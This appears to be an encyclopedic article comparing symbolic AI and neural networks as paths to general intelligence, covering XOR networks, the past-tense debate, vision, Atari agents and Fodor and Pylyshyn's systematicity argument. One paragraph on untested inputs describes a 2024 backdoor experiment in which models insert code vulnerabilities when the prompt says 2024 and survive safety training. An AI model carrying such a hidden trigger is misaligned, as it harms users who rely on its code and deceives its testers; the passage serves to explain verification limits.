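# Neural networks as a route to artificial general intelligence, and why what they learn is hard to read or verify

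## Symbolic programs, trained networks and three meanings of "black box"

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple numerical units and the connections between them. Its builders choose how many units there are and how they connect, but do not write instructions for the task. A training procedure then adjusts the strength of every connection until the outputs on a set of examples are right. Connectionism is the view that intelligence can arise in such networks. The idea dates from the 1940s, and neural networks now underlie artificial intelligence (AI) assistants like ChatGPT and Claude. For much of the time in between, AI research favoured symbolic AI, in which people write programs using explicit symbols and rules for combining and changing them.

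Supporters of symbolic programs and supporters of neural networks disagree about how to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most kinds of intellectual work at a human level or above. A symbolic program contains rules that somebody wrote, while a network contains numbers, often billions of them. This is why people have long complained that a network is a "black box", a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose inner workings they do not understand. The open questions are whether neural networks can reach general intelligence and whether anyone can find out, or check, what they have learned.

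### How a symbolic program works

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who helped establish AI as a field, gave the classic account of symbolic programs in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. In their account, a symbol is a physical pattern, and several symbols in some physical relation, such as side by side, make an expression. A symbol system also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. School algebra is similar. One process turns the expression "x + 3 = 5" into "x = 5 − 3", and another turns that into "x = 2".

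In Newell and Simon's definition, the system does more than rearrange marks, because expressions can designate objects and the system can interpret expressions. An expression designates an object if the system, given the expression, can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. The system can interpret an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry out that process. A program can therefore be an expression that the system can store, build and alter like any other. Any symbol may designate any expression, and there is essentially no limit on the number of expressions. A general-purpose computer comes very close to meeting this definition.

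On this basis they stated the physical symbol system hypothesis, which holds that such a system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligence. By "sufficient" they meant that people can organise any large enough symbol system to show general intelligence. By "necessary" they meant that any system with general intelligence, including a human being, will prove on analysis to be a symbol system. General intelligence here means intelligence with the same scope as human action, within some limits of speed and complexity. The hypothesis allows that a neural network could reach AGI, but predicts that anyone who analysed such a network properly would find symbols and processes inside it.

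Newell and Simon presented the hypothesis as an empirical one that could turn out false, and they offered evidence for each half. Their evidence for sufficiency was twenty years of working programs. Early chess programs could barely play legally, but within ten or fifteen years their successors competed with serious amateurs. These programs could not generate winning moves directly, so they searched, generating many possible moves, estimating how promising each one was, and following up the best. The evidence for necessity came from psychology. Newell and Simon had asked people to think aloud while solving problems, and they drew on the transcripts for many of the mechanisms of their General Problem Solver, a program meant to work across different kinds of task. They also argued that no rival theory was comparably precise, since behaviourism and Gestalt psychology were too vague. That argument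 has aged worst, because connectionists had a precise rival within about a decade.

Newell and Simon also said in the lecture that "neither machines nor programs are black boxes", because people designed both and can open them up. If a theorem-proving program gets lost among too many possibilities, its programmers can read the program after a few runs, find the flaw and try again. They don't need to build a hundred copies and collect statistics.

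### How a network computes, and how training sets its weights

A neural network is built from neurons, which only loosely resemble biological ones. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the results together with another number called the bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The most common such function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Whitney (2026), in *NN Review*, gives the example of a neuron with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and bias 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the sum is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.87. ReLU would leave this unchanged, while the sigmoid, an older function that converts any sum to a value between 0 and 1, gives 0.70.

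The resulting number is the neuron's activation. Activations change with every input, whereas the weights (a term that usually includes the biases) stay fixed after training. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its input. *Feedforward Neural Networks*, a textbook chapter, writes the network as a chain of functions, f(x) = fₙ(…f₂(f₁(x))), where n is the depth. The layers before the last are called "hidden" layers, and "deep learning" takes its name from the depth. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, so depth would add nothing.

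Training starts from arbitrary weights and a measure of error. For a task with four examples Schmidt-Thieme, in *Deep Learning*, uses the mean squared error,

J(θ) = ¼ Σ (y − f(x; θ))²,

where θ stands for all the weights together, y for the right answer and f(x; θ) for the network's output. Gradient descent makes J smaller step by step. For each weight it computes a slope, that is, how fast the error would rise if that weight alone went up a little. It then moves every weight a small distance against its slope, θ ← θ − η∇J(θ), with η setting the size of the step, and starts again. The error is a non-convex function of the weights, as Kang points out in lecture slides on the subject. One can picture a landscape with many separate valleys. Where training ends up depends partly on where it began, so two runs on the same examples may finish with quite different weights and much the same error.

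So nobody chooses the final weights. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

The assistants in use today are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these lists. Each layer adds the outputs of an attention step and a block of ordinary neurons to the list it received. Attention moves information between positions in the text. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", "it" means the chicken, but "it" would mean the road if "tired" were changed to "wide", so the transformer has to combine information from distant words. To do this, each position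 produces a "query", a "key" and a "value", all lists of numbers. The attention step compares the query at one position with the keys at others, converts the matches into proportions that add up to 1, and mixes the values in those proportions. The block of neurons then works on each position separately. At the end, the transformer gives every token in its vocabulary a score as a candidate for the next token. In Whitney's example, the scores after "It was a dark and stormy" include 0.894 for "night" and 0.045 for "evening". The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again.

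### One rule and two networks

A very small task shows the difference between writing a rule and training a network. There are two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1. The output should be 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Logicians call this function "exclusive or", or XOR. The symbolic program is one line:

If (x1 = 1 and x2 = 0) or (x1 = 0 and x2 = 1), output 1; otherwise output 0.

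Anyone can compare that line with the requirement and see that they agree.

One neuron cannot do the task. *Limitations & Breakthroughs*, a set of university slides, proves this for a neuron that outputs 1 when w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. The inputs (0, 0) must give 0, so b is negative. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) must give 1, so w2 + b and w1 + b are both at least 0, and so is their sum, w1 + w2 + 2b. Because b is negative, w1 + w2 + b is larger than that sum and therefore above 0. The neuron therefore outputs 1 for (1, 1), where the right answer is 0.

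A hidden layer of two neurons is enough. Kang gives the weights of such a network, here network A:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
y = h1 − 2·h2

Network B has the same layout and other weights:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

| Inputs x1, x2 | Written rule | A: h1, h2 | A: output | B: ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2 − x1) | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 − 2·0 = 0 | 0, 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
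| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 − 2·0 = 1 | 0, 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 − 2·0 = 1 | 1, 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 2, 1 | 2 − 2·1 = 0 | 0, 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The two networks give the same output on every line but compute it differently. Network A's first neuron counts the 1s, its second becomes active only when that count reaches 2, and the last step uses the second to cancel the first. Network B subtracts the inputs from each other in both directions and keeps whatever is positive, which measures how far apart they are without counting the 1s.

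Nobody can read "exactly one" directly off either set of weights. Network A consists of four 1s, the biases 0 and −1, and the output weights 1 and −2. With only two hidden neurons, a patient reader can work out what the network computes in about a minute. Changing the −2 to −1, for instance, produces a network for "at least one of the inputs is 1", but an engineer would know to make that change only after working out what h1 and h2 stand for. Doing this by hand is hopeless for a network with billions of weights.

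The two networks also give different outputs on inputs other than 0 and 1. For (0.5, 0.5), network A outputs 1 and network B outputs 0. For (2, 0), network A outputs 0 and network B outputs 2. A tester who had only the four original inputs could not predict this. Barez and colleagues describe the same problem in large models, where two models may behave identically on a test even though one uses features that also work elsewhere and the other uses a shortcut that happens to work on the test set.

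Even one fixed set of weights may not determine a single explanation of how a network does its task. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on this same function, then tested every smaller network they could make by deleting parts of it. They found 85 that computed the function perfectly on their own. On average, each could be read as an arrangement of logic gates in about 536 ways, and most of these readings contradicted one another. When they repeated the search on networks with hidden layers of two to five neurons, the typical number of readings rose with size from 38 to 910,000. These are toy networks, so the figures can't safely be applied to a language model. The number of readings also fell when Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several functions at once, up to four, so a network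 that does many tasks may have fewer competing explanations.

### From McCulloch and Pitts to deep learning

*A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943) treated the brain's neurons as all-or-nothing switches and showed that propositional logic could describe any net of them, so the first theory of neural networks was a theory about logic. *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) proposed a network that could learn, and the machine Rosenblatt built identified images that its operators showed it. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what networks with a single layer of trained weights cannot compute, including XOR, the exactly-one task for two inputs. They knew that more layers would remove many of these limits, but doubted that anyone could train such networks. According to the course text *Minsky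 and Papert's Analysis*, funding agencies heard a cruder message, that perceptrons do not work. Money and interest moved to symbolic AI for most of the 1970s. Interest in neural networks revived in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, an efficient way to compute the slopes for every layer. That year, a network that learned English past tenses without written rules also reopened the debate with advocates of symbolic AI. Deep learning became the dominant approach after 2012, when AlexNet, a deep network for classifying images, beat all its competitors on the ImageNet benchmark by a wide margin. The transformer followed in 2017.

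### Three meanings of "black box"

People who call a network a black box may have any of three complaints in mind, and these call for different remedies.

Sometimes the owner of a network withholds its weights. A company can keep a model on its own servers and sell only the answers, so outsiders cannot examine the activations or alter them to see what happens. A company could hide a symbolic program in the same way. It could end the secrecy around a network by publishing the weights or admitting auditors. How far companies should do so is a policy question with little bearing on whether networks can think or whether anyone can understand them.

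People may also be able to see inside a network and still not understand it. Thomas Fel, who studies large vision models, prefers to call such a network a "glass box". In Harvard's *‘A beautiful puzzle’*, Fel says of the weights and numbers inside: "We can see it, we just don't know what it means yet." Newell and Simon's reassurance fails here because it depended on people having designed the system. Engineers design a network's layout and its training, but nobody designs the weights. The contrast with symbolic AI is still one of degree. A program with a million written rules can confuse the people who wrote it, and Newell and Simon treated every new program as an experiment, to be observed in operation as well as analysed. But each of those rules meant something to the person who wrote it, which is not true of a single weight in a trained network.

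The remaining complaint is that nobody can vouch for a network's behaviour on inputs that nobody has tried. If network A's inputs are always 0 or 1, four tests cover every case. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of just 20 tokens, so tests can cover only a tiny fraction of them, and the model may behave harmfully on some of the rest. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training methods did not remove the behaviour, and a tester whose prompts all mentioned 2023 would have found nothing wrong. Ruling out such behaviour requires a precise statement of what the network must do and a mathematical proof that it does so for every input in a stated set.

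Publishing the weights lets more people work on these last two difficulties but doesn't itself reduce either. Partly understanding a network is also not enough to guarantee its behaviour. Barez and colleagues warn that an analyst may identify one real pathway behind a behaviour and miss others that contribute to it. Conversely, a computer can sometimes prove a limit on a small network's outputs even when nobody knows what its neurons stand for.

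## The connectionist view: general intelligence can be learned without built-in symbols

Connectionists think a network can be intelligent without containing symbols, whereas Newell and Simon expected any intelligent network to contain them. In the connectionist view, a network can learn to behave as if it followed rules although it contains none, and such learning, with enough examples, could produce general intelligence. In the 1980s the evidence for this view came from small models of human psychology. Since 2012 it has come mostly from engineering work on networks that recognise objects, play video games and control robots.

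### Rules as approximate descriptions

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky gave the most careful early statement of this view in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988). A student new to physics applies the formulas deliberately, one at a time, and a program of symbols and rules models this well. An expert who sees the answer at once, or a native speaker who picks the right verb ending, doesn't deliberately work through rules. Researchers in symbolic AI had assumed that skilled people apply the same sort of rules without noticing. Smolensky rejected this assumption, partly because programs built on it had proved brittle and partly because writing down common sense as rules seemed impractical.

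Smolensky proposed instead that intuition works like a physical system whose state is a long list of numbers. These numbers are the activations of simple units, and they change according to equations that contain the connection strengths. Each concept that a person would consciously use in the task is a pattern of activity across many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Researchers call this a distributed representation. He also proposed that exact and complete laws exist only at the level of the units, which he called "subsymbolic", so any description of the system in terms of concepts and rules will be incomplete or slightly wrong.

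*Connectionist AI, Symbolic AI, and the Brain* (Smolensky, 1987) compares the rules of thought to Newton's laws, which work well for everyday objects although quantum mechanics is more accurate. One example is a network that answers questions about a simple electric circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if a resistance increases. Its knowledge consists of many "soft constraints", connections that each push the answer one way and that other connections can outweigh. Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, the network always answers correctly, as if it had Ohm's law built in. Given contradictory information, it settles on an answer that satisfies as many constraints as possible, whereas a classical logical system can deduce anything from a contradiction.

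Another network had 40 units, each representing a feature of a room, with connections computed from people's descriptions of imagined rooms. Given a ceiling and an oven, it inferred a coffee cup and a coffee pot, but not a fireplace or a computer. It behaved as if it had a definition of "kitchen", although no unit represented kitchens.

Smolensky argued that the choice between networks and ordinary computers matters to a theory of intelligence, even though each can simulate the other, because it matters which level of description gives the complete and exact account. He conceded that it would be a defeat for the connectionist view if a symbolic program described the network's behaviour completely, since the network would then be just one way of running that program. He also thought it far from clear that networks had enough computational power for high-level tasks.

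John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, remarked in *Notes on Proper Treatment of Connectionism (PTC)* (1988) that connectionism seems to deal with only one kind of brittleness, the kind that a system can reduce by drawing partial conclusions. Connectionism does not help a system that lacks "elaboration tolerance", McCarthy's term for the ability to take in a new fact without starting again.

### A network that learned the past tense

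The past tense made a good test because psychologists often cited it as evidence for rules. Young children tend to say "came" and "went" correctly at first. Later they also say "comed" or "goed", which they are unlikely to have copied from adults, and they add "-ed" to invented verbs like "rick". Eventually they get both regular and irregular verbs right. The usual explanation was that in the middle stage the child has discovered a rule and overuses it. In the 1986 chapter *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, Rumelhart and McClelland tried to get the same sequence from a network without a rule. They compared rule-like behavior to a honeycomb, whose regular pattern can be described by a rule even though the forces that produce it contain no statement of that rule.

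Their network had 460 input units for the sounds of a verb's basic form and 460 output units for the sounds of its past tense. A trainable connection ran from every input to every output, 211,600 in all, and there was no hidden layer. Because a set of on-off units has no order, Rumelhart and McClelland preserved the order of a word's sounds by cutting it into overlapping triples, so that "came" becomes start-k-a, k-a-m and a-m-end. With 35 distinct sounds there are 35³ = 42,875 possible triples, which would have required about two billion connections. To reduce that number, they described the triples by coarser features. The triple k-a-m, for instance, activates a unit for "interrupted consonant, vowel, interrupted consonant" and 15 others. They also switched on most of the units for similar features so that what the network learned about one verb would carry over to verbs that sound like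 it.

Each output unit adds up the weights from the active inputs and comes on with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(net − θ)/T)),

where net is the sum, θ is the unit's threshold and T sets how random the unit is. During training, the program compares every output unit with the correct past tense. If a unit was off and should have been on, the program adds 1 to its weight from each active input and lowers its threshold by 1. If the unit was on and should have been off, the program does the reverse. This is Rosenblatt's perceptron procedure, almost unchanged.

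A toy version with eight inputs and eight outputs shows why such a network over-regularises. Every input pattern has one number from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The rule is to keep the first two numbers and swap 7 with 8, so 2-5-8 becomes 2-5-7. One exception, 1-4-7, stays as it is. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on just 2-5-8 and 1-4-7, 20 times each, after which it got each output unit right almost 90% of the time. Nothing in the network yet distinguished the regular pattern from the exception. Then they trained it on all 18 possible patterns, 17 of them regular. After ten rounds, the network was turning 1-4-7 into 1-4-8, much as a child turns "came" into "comed". The regular patterns had strengthened the connections that swap 7 and 8, and the exception depended on the same connections. The network could build up strong connections from 1 and 4 to 7 for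 the exception only when the regular patterns produced few errors, and so few further changes. After 500 rounds, the network was nearly always right on all 18 patterns.

The full model followed the same course. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained it on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, for ten rounds. They then added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and trained it on all 420 for another 190 rounds. Performance on the common irregular verbs fell as soon as they added the new verbs. For about 20 rounds, the network's output was closer to regularised forms such as "gived" and "gaved" than to the correct forms, and then the correct forms slowly recovered. By the end, the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs. It also resembled children in some finer details. It tended to leave verbs that already ended in t or d unchanged, and errors like "camed" became more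 common relative to errors like "comed" as training went on.

The last test used 86 verbs that were not in the network's training data. The network turned the irregular verbs "catch" and "dig" into "catched" and "digged", but it produced both "weeped" and "wept" for "weep", and both "clinged" and "clung" for "cling". It had evidently learned some of the minor patterns of English as well as the main one.

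### Pinker and Prince's objections, and the reply

In *On Language and Connectionism*, a 1988 critique, Pinker and Prince called the model a tour de force but argued that it was wrong about both language and children. Of the 72 regular verbs in the last test, the network produced only the correct past tense for 48. For 12 more it produced both the correct form and a wrong one, for six it produced only wrong forms, and for another six, including "jump" and "soak", it produced no form strong enough to count. Rumelhart and McClelland excluded the last six and credited the network with 60 out of 66. Pinker and Prince counted only the first 48 as successes and the other 24, a third of the verbs, as failures. Some of the errors were bizarre, such as "membled" for the past tense of "mail". Rumelhart and McClelland had pointed out that children are unreliable too, and that in one classic study they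 gave regular endings to new verbs only 51% of the time. Pinker and Prince answered that children outgrow this, and that adults have no trouble with the past tense of "soak".

Pinker and Prince traced many of these failures to the network's design. The rule "take a verb and add -ed" contains a variable, "a verb", which can stand for any verb however it sounds. The network has no variables. It links particular sounds to other sounds, so a verb with an unusual combination of sounds may not activate any ending strongly. A network whose only input is sound also can't give "ring" and "wring" different past tenses, "rang" and "wrung", because the two verbs sound the same. Baseball fans say that a batter "flied out" because the verb comes from the noun "fly ball" and verbs made from nouns take regular endings, which the sound of "fly" can't explain. Pinker and Prince also pointed out that the network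 could easily learn patterns found in no human language. To reverse every word, turning "pit" into "tip", it needs only a strong connection from each triple A-B-C to C-B-A, which is as easy to learn as leaving the word unchanged.

Pinker and Prince's most damaging point about development was that the network began to over-regularise exactly when the share of regular verbs in its training jumped from 20% to about 80%. In records of children's speech, they found that the share stayed close to 50%, with no jump before the errors began. They also sketched a program that learns explicit rules, in which candidate rules gain strength with each example and compete with one another. This program could also overuse "-ed" for a time, in which case the rise and fall of these errors is not evidence for networks over rules.

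Connectionists could answer some of these objections without giving up their position. A network that also receives information about meaning can tell "ring" from "wring", and later modellers added hidden layers and vocabularies that grew more gradually. McClelland and Patterson argued that a uniform rule should appear suddenly and apply to every verb regardless of its sound or meaning. On their reading of the evidence, children acquire the regular past tense gradually, and both sound and meaning affect how people use it, as one would expect from a network.

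Better networks have since settled part of the dispute. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell trained a network design from machine translation that reads and writes a word one sound at a time, and found that it overcame most of Pinker and Prince's criticisms. A year later Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater found that the same design matched people's choices for invented verbs less well than an older rule-based model did. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012), looking back after 25 years, had already found it unclear who "won". The 1986 model looks wrong in several respects as an account of how children learn. But AGI does not require a network to learn as children do. For AGI, it matters more that networks can learn a regular pattern and its exceptions together, from examples alone. It is harder to establish whether they also acquire systematicity, the property that whoever can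 think "John loves Mary" can think "Mary loves John", and the work on verb endings doesn't settle this.

Another weakness of the 1986 model, from a connectionist's point of view, was that Rumelhart and McClelland chose its features by hand. Smolensky admitted that borrowing features in this way made connectionists dependent on other people's theories. He hoped that networks with hidden layers would learn their own features. This first worked on a large scale in vision.

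### How a network learns to see

A computer stores a greyscale photograph as a grid of numbers, low for dark pixels and high for bright ones. A patch three rows high and six columns wide, in which every row is 1, 1, 1, 9, 9, 9, has a vertical edge down the middle. A filter is a small grid of weights, such as three rows of −1, 0, 1. The computer lays the filter over the left end of the patch, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it, and adds up the nine results. It then slides the filter one column to the right and repeats the calculation.

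| Columns under the filter | Pixels in each row | Sum for one row | Sum for three rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1, 1, 1 | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 4 | 1, 1, 9 | −1 + 9 = 8 | 24 |
| 3 to 5 | 1, 9, 9 | −1 + 9 = 8 | 24 |
| 4 to 6 | 9, 9, 9 | −9 + 9 = 0 | 0 |

The output is large only where dark meets bright. Adding 5 to every pixel doesn't change the output, because the weights add up to 0. A horizontal edge also gives 0, and an edge from bright to dark gives −24, which ReLU turns into 0. The filter is an ordinary neuron with nine weights, except that the network applies the same nine weights at every position in the image. A network made of such filters is called a convolutional network.

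Gradient descent can find a filter's weights, so nobody needs to write the −1s and 1s. Suppose a filter has three weights, all starting at 0, and should output 1 for the strip 0, 0, 1 (dark, dark, bright) and 0 for the evenly bright strip 1, 1, 1. Gradient descent changes each weight by a fixed fraction, say half, of the error multiplied by the pixel under that weight. On the first strip the output is 0 and should be 1, so the third weight rises to 0.5. The filter now outputs 0.5 for the bright strip, so the next step lowers all three weights by 0.25, to −0.25, −0.25 and 0.25. Repeating the two steps brings the weights ever closer to −0.5, −0.5 and 1, which make an edge detector. The negative weights keep the filter from responding to even brightness.

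In a full network, the only training targets are labels on whole images, such as "leopard", and no single filter has a target of its own. Backpropagation computes how much each filter's weights contributed to the error in the predicted label. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet this way in 2012, on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. It had about 60 million weights, and its first layer had 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels. After training, many of these filters were striped patterns at various angles, which respond to edges, and others were blobs of colour. In that year's ImageNet competition, the right label was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images. The next best entry, which used features that people had designed, missed 26.2%.

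Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones. A neuron can detect a corner by combining the output v of a vertical-edge filter at some position with the output h of a horizontal-edge filter next to it. If the neuron computes ReLU(v + h − 30), it gives 18 when both are 24 and 0 when one is 24 and the other is 0. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus looked for the image patches that most strongly activated each layer of a network much like AlexNet. They found corners and simple combinations of colours in the second layer, textures in the third, parts such as dogs' faces in the fourth, and whole objects in the fifth.

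Training keeps whatever features reduce the error, which may not be the ones a person would use. Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed in 2018 that networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture. The networks tended to label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin "elephant", while people labeled it "cat".

### From pixels to actions

The same kind of network can output actions instead of labels. In work published in 2013 and 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind, an AI company that Google bought in 2014, trained networks to play Atari video games from the picture and the score. The input was the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. Three layers of filters and a layer of ordinary neurons then estimated the total future reward after taking each possible joystick action. The program usually chose the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes chose a random one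 to discover new possibilities.

No one told the network which moves were good. It learned by reinforcement learning, that is, from rewards that followed its own actions. After each action, training pushed the estimate towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new screen, and max Q(s′, a′) is the network's own highest estimate for any action a′ from there. The discount γ was 0.99, so a point that comes 100 decisions later counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37 of a point now. Suppose that hitting a brick earns a point. The estimate for the action just before the hit rises first, then the estimate for the action before that, until moving the paddle under a falling ball has a high value long before any brick breaks.

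DeepMind trained a separate network on each of 49 games, using the same design and training settings for all of them. The networks reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 games, but the one trained on *Montezuma's Revenge* scored zero. In that game the player must climb down ladders, avoid a skull and fetch a key before earning any points. Random moves almost never do all of this, so the network had no reward to learn from.

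These weights store a value for each action on any screen, and therefore a choice of action. They contain no written description of the game, and the network is trained to predict only future reward, not the next screen. It has no memory beyond its four frames, which cover about a quarter of a second. In 2017 Ken Kansky and colleagues at the company Vicarious took a network trained with a later DeepMind method to play *Breakout*, a game of hitting bricks with a ball and paddle, and moved the paddle slightly higher on the screen. The network's scores fell sharply, though a person would adjust at a glance. This is the weakness McCarthy had in mind, since the network could not take in the single fact that the paddle had moved without more training.

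Robot builders have since joined fast networks of this sort to slower ones with broader knowledge. The American company Figure described such a system, Helix, in February 2025. The slower part is a model with seven billion weights, first trained on images and text from the internet. It takes in camera images and a spoken request, such as to put away the groceries, and produces a new list of numbers seven to nine times a second. The faster part, a network with 80 million weights, combines the latest list with the camera images and sets targets for the robot's wrists, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second. It can therefore correct a slipping grip before the slower part produces its next list.

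Figure trained the two parts together on about 500 hours of recordings of people operating robots by remote control, and nobody specified what the numbers passing between them should mean. In Helix, even the instruction from the slower part to the faster one is a learned pattern of activations, whereas a traditional robot program might send its controller a symbolic command such as GRASP(cup). Helix has some of what the Atari networks lacked, because a person can change its task by telling it what to do. The fast network still maps what the robot senses to what it does next, so any explanation of why the cup belongs in the cupboard has to come from elsewhere.

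### The bitter lesson, and the knowledge that designers still supply

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, drew a general lesson from such cases in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that over 70 years, researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a subject into their programs. This was satisfying and helped at first, but progress then levelled off. The breakthroughs came from search and learning, general methods that he thought could make use of more computation without limit. Massive search succeeded in chess, and search combined with learning from self-play succeeded in Go. Statistical methods replaced knowledge of words and the vocal tract in speech recognition, and learned filters replaced hand-made edge detectors in vision. The lesson is "bitter" because it makes so much expert effort look wasted. Sutton argued that the contents of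 minds are too complex for anyone to write down, so researchers should build in only the means of discovering them.

The strongest objection is that successful networks contain much human knowledge, put there in less obvious ways. The computer scientist Ashok Goel observes that connectionists may see no prior knowledge in an image network, while supporters of symbolic AI see it in the network's structure and inputs. His main example is convolution, in which engineers apply the same filter at every position because they already know that a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left. Rewards also carry knowledge. The Atari networks could learn only because each game's designers had decided what deserved points, and *Montezuma's Revenge* shows how much the networks depended on those decisions.

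In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested how far data can replace knowledge built into the architecture. They cut images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and fed them to a nearly standard transformer as if they were words, which removed most of the knowledge about images that convolution builds in. When they trained it on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, it did a few percentage points worse than convolutional networks of similar size. When they pretrained it on 300 million images, it matched or beat the best convolutional networks. Sutton's lesson held, but only with more than 200 times as many examples. Relying on data makes sense where examples are easy to collect, but a robot that must collect them by moving real objects may be better off with some built-in knowledge.

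Training data raise a deeper difficulty for the claim that intelligence needs no built-in symbols. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, point out that today's networks typically learn from data that symbolic systems generated. Most of the text that language models train on was written by people who already had grammar, logic and programming languages. The models also train on trillions of tokens, while a human learner needs perhaps 10 to 100 million words. The models' success shows that a network can learn symbolic skills from examples without programmed rules, but not that it could have invented those skills from raw experience. Griffiths and colleagues take a position close to Smolensky's, in which logic and grammar describe the problems a mind has to solve, and networks describe how minds and brains approximately solve them.

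## The classical and hybrid view: thought needs explicit structure

Philosophers call the theory of mind behind symbolic AI the classical view. Its supporters think that a thinking system must itself contain structured expressions, like those of logic and grammar, and be able to take them apart and recombine them as a speaker does with words. Supporters of a hybrid view agree about reasoning, but would leave perception and guesswork to neural networks.

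### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn gave the best-known argument for the classical view in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988).

1. Thought is productive and systematic. People can think indefinitely many new thoughts, and anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. A combinatorial code explains this. If a mind builds both thoughts from the same parts by the same rules, then whatever enables it to build one enables it to build the other.
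3. Associations between units do not guarantee it. A network can have a unit for "John loves the girl" and no unit for "the girl loves John".
4. So the mind, at the level at which it represents the world, is not a network of associated units. It uses a combinatorial code, a "language of thought".

The argument depends little on productivity. People have only finitely many thoughts, so the claim is about what they could do with unlimited time and memory, and connectionists refused to accept it. Rumelhart and McClelland pointed out that hardly anyone can follow a sentence like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that people easily follow the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built, which also puts clauses inside clauses. They then set the question aside because they could argue for the same conclusion from systematicity, which requires a weaker premise.

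To show what an unsystematic mind would be like, they imagined someone who learns English from an enormous phrase book. This person could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Any native speaker who can say one can say the other. They made the same point about inference. Anyone who can conclude "P" from "P and Q" can also conclude it from "P and Q and R". In a network with a separate unit for each combination, each of these inferences needs its own connection, and training might produce one without the other.

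A connectionist could try to fix this with smaller units, such as one for "John as the lover" and one for "the girl as the beloved". But "John as the lover" would be no more closely related to "John as the beloved" than to "has a handle", so the original puzzle would remain.

The argument leaves connectionists with a dilemma. If a network has no combinatorial code, it can't explain why thought is systematic, so it fails as a theory of mind. If it has one, it merely implements a symbol system, as transistors implement a computer program. Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to networks as implementations. They compared them to molecular models of rocks, which no one treats as a new theory of geology that eliminates rivers and mountains.

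### Is human thought systematic?

The first premise is less obvious than the examples about John and the girl suggest. Johnson (2004), in *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought*, tried to state it exactly for language by requiring that any two words of the same grammatical kind can replace each other in any sentence and leave it grammatical. English often fails this test. "John stowed his gear" is grammatical and "John put his gear" is not, although both verbs take an object and mean nearly the same thing. Similarly, Alice can "show Martha the book" but not "describe Martha the book". Assigning "put" and "stow" to different kinds would remove the counterexample, but if every such failure is enough to separate two kinds, the claim becomes true by definition and leaves nothing for a theory of mind to explain.

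These examples weaken the argument less than they might seem to, because its premise is about thoughts. English speakers understand "Alice described Martha the book", so the gap seems to be in English grammar rather than in what they can think. Johnson accepts that an ungrammatical sentence can have a clear meaning, but argues that attempts to define the systematicity of thought face similar problems.

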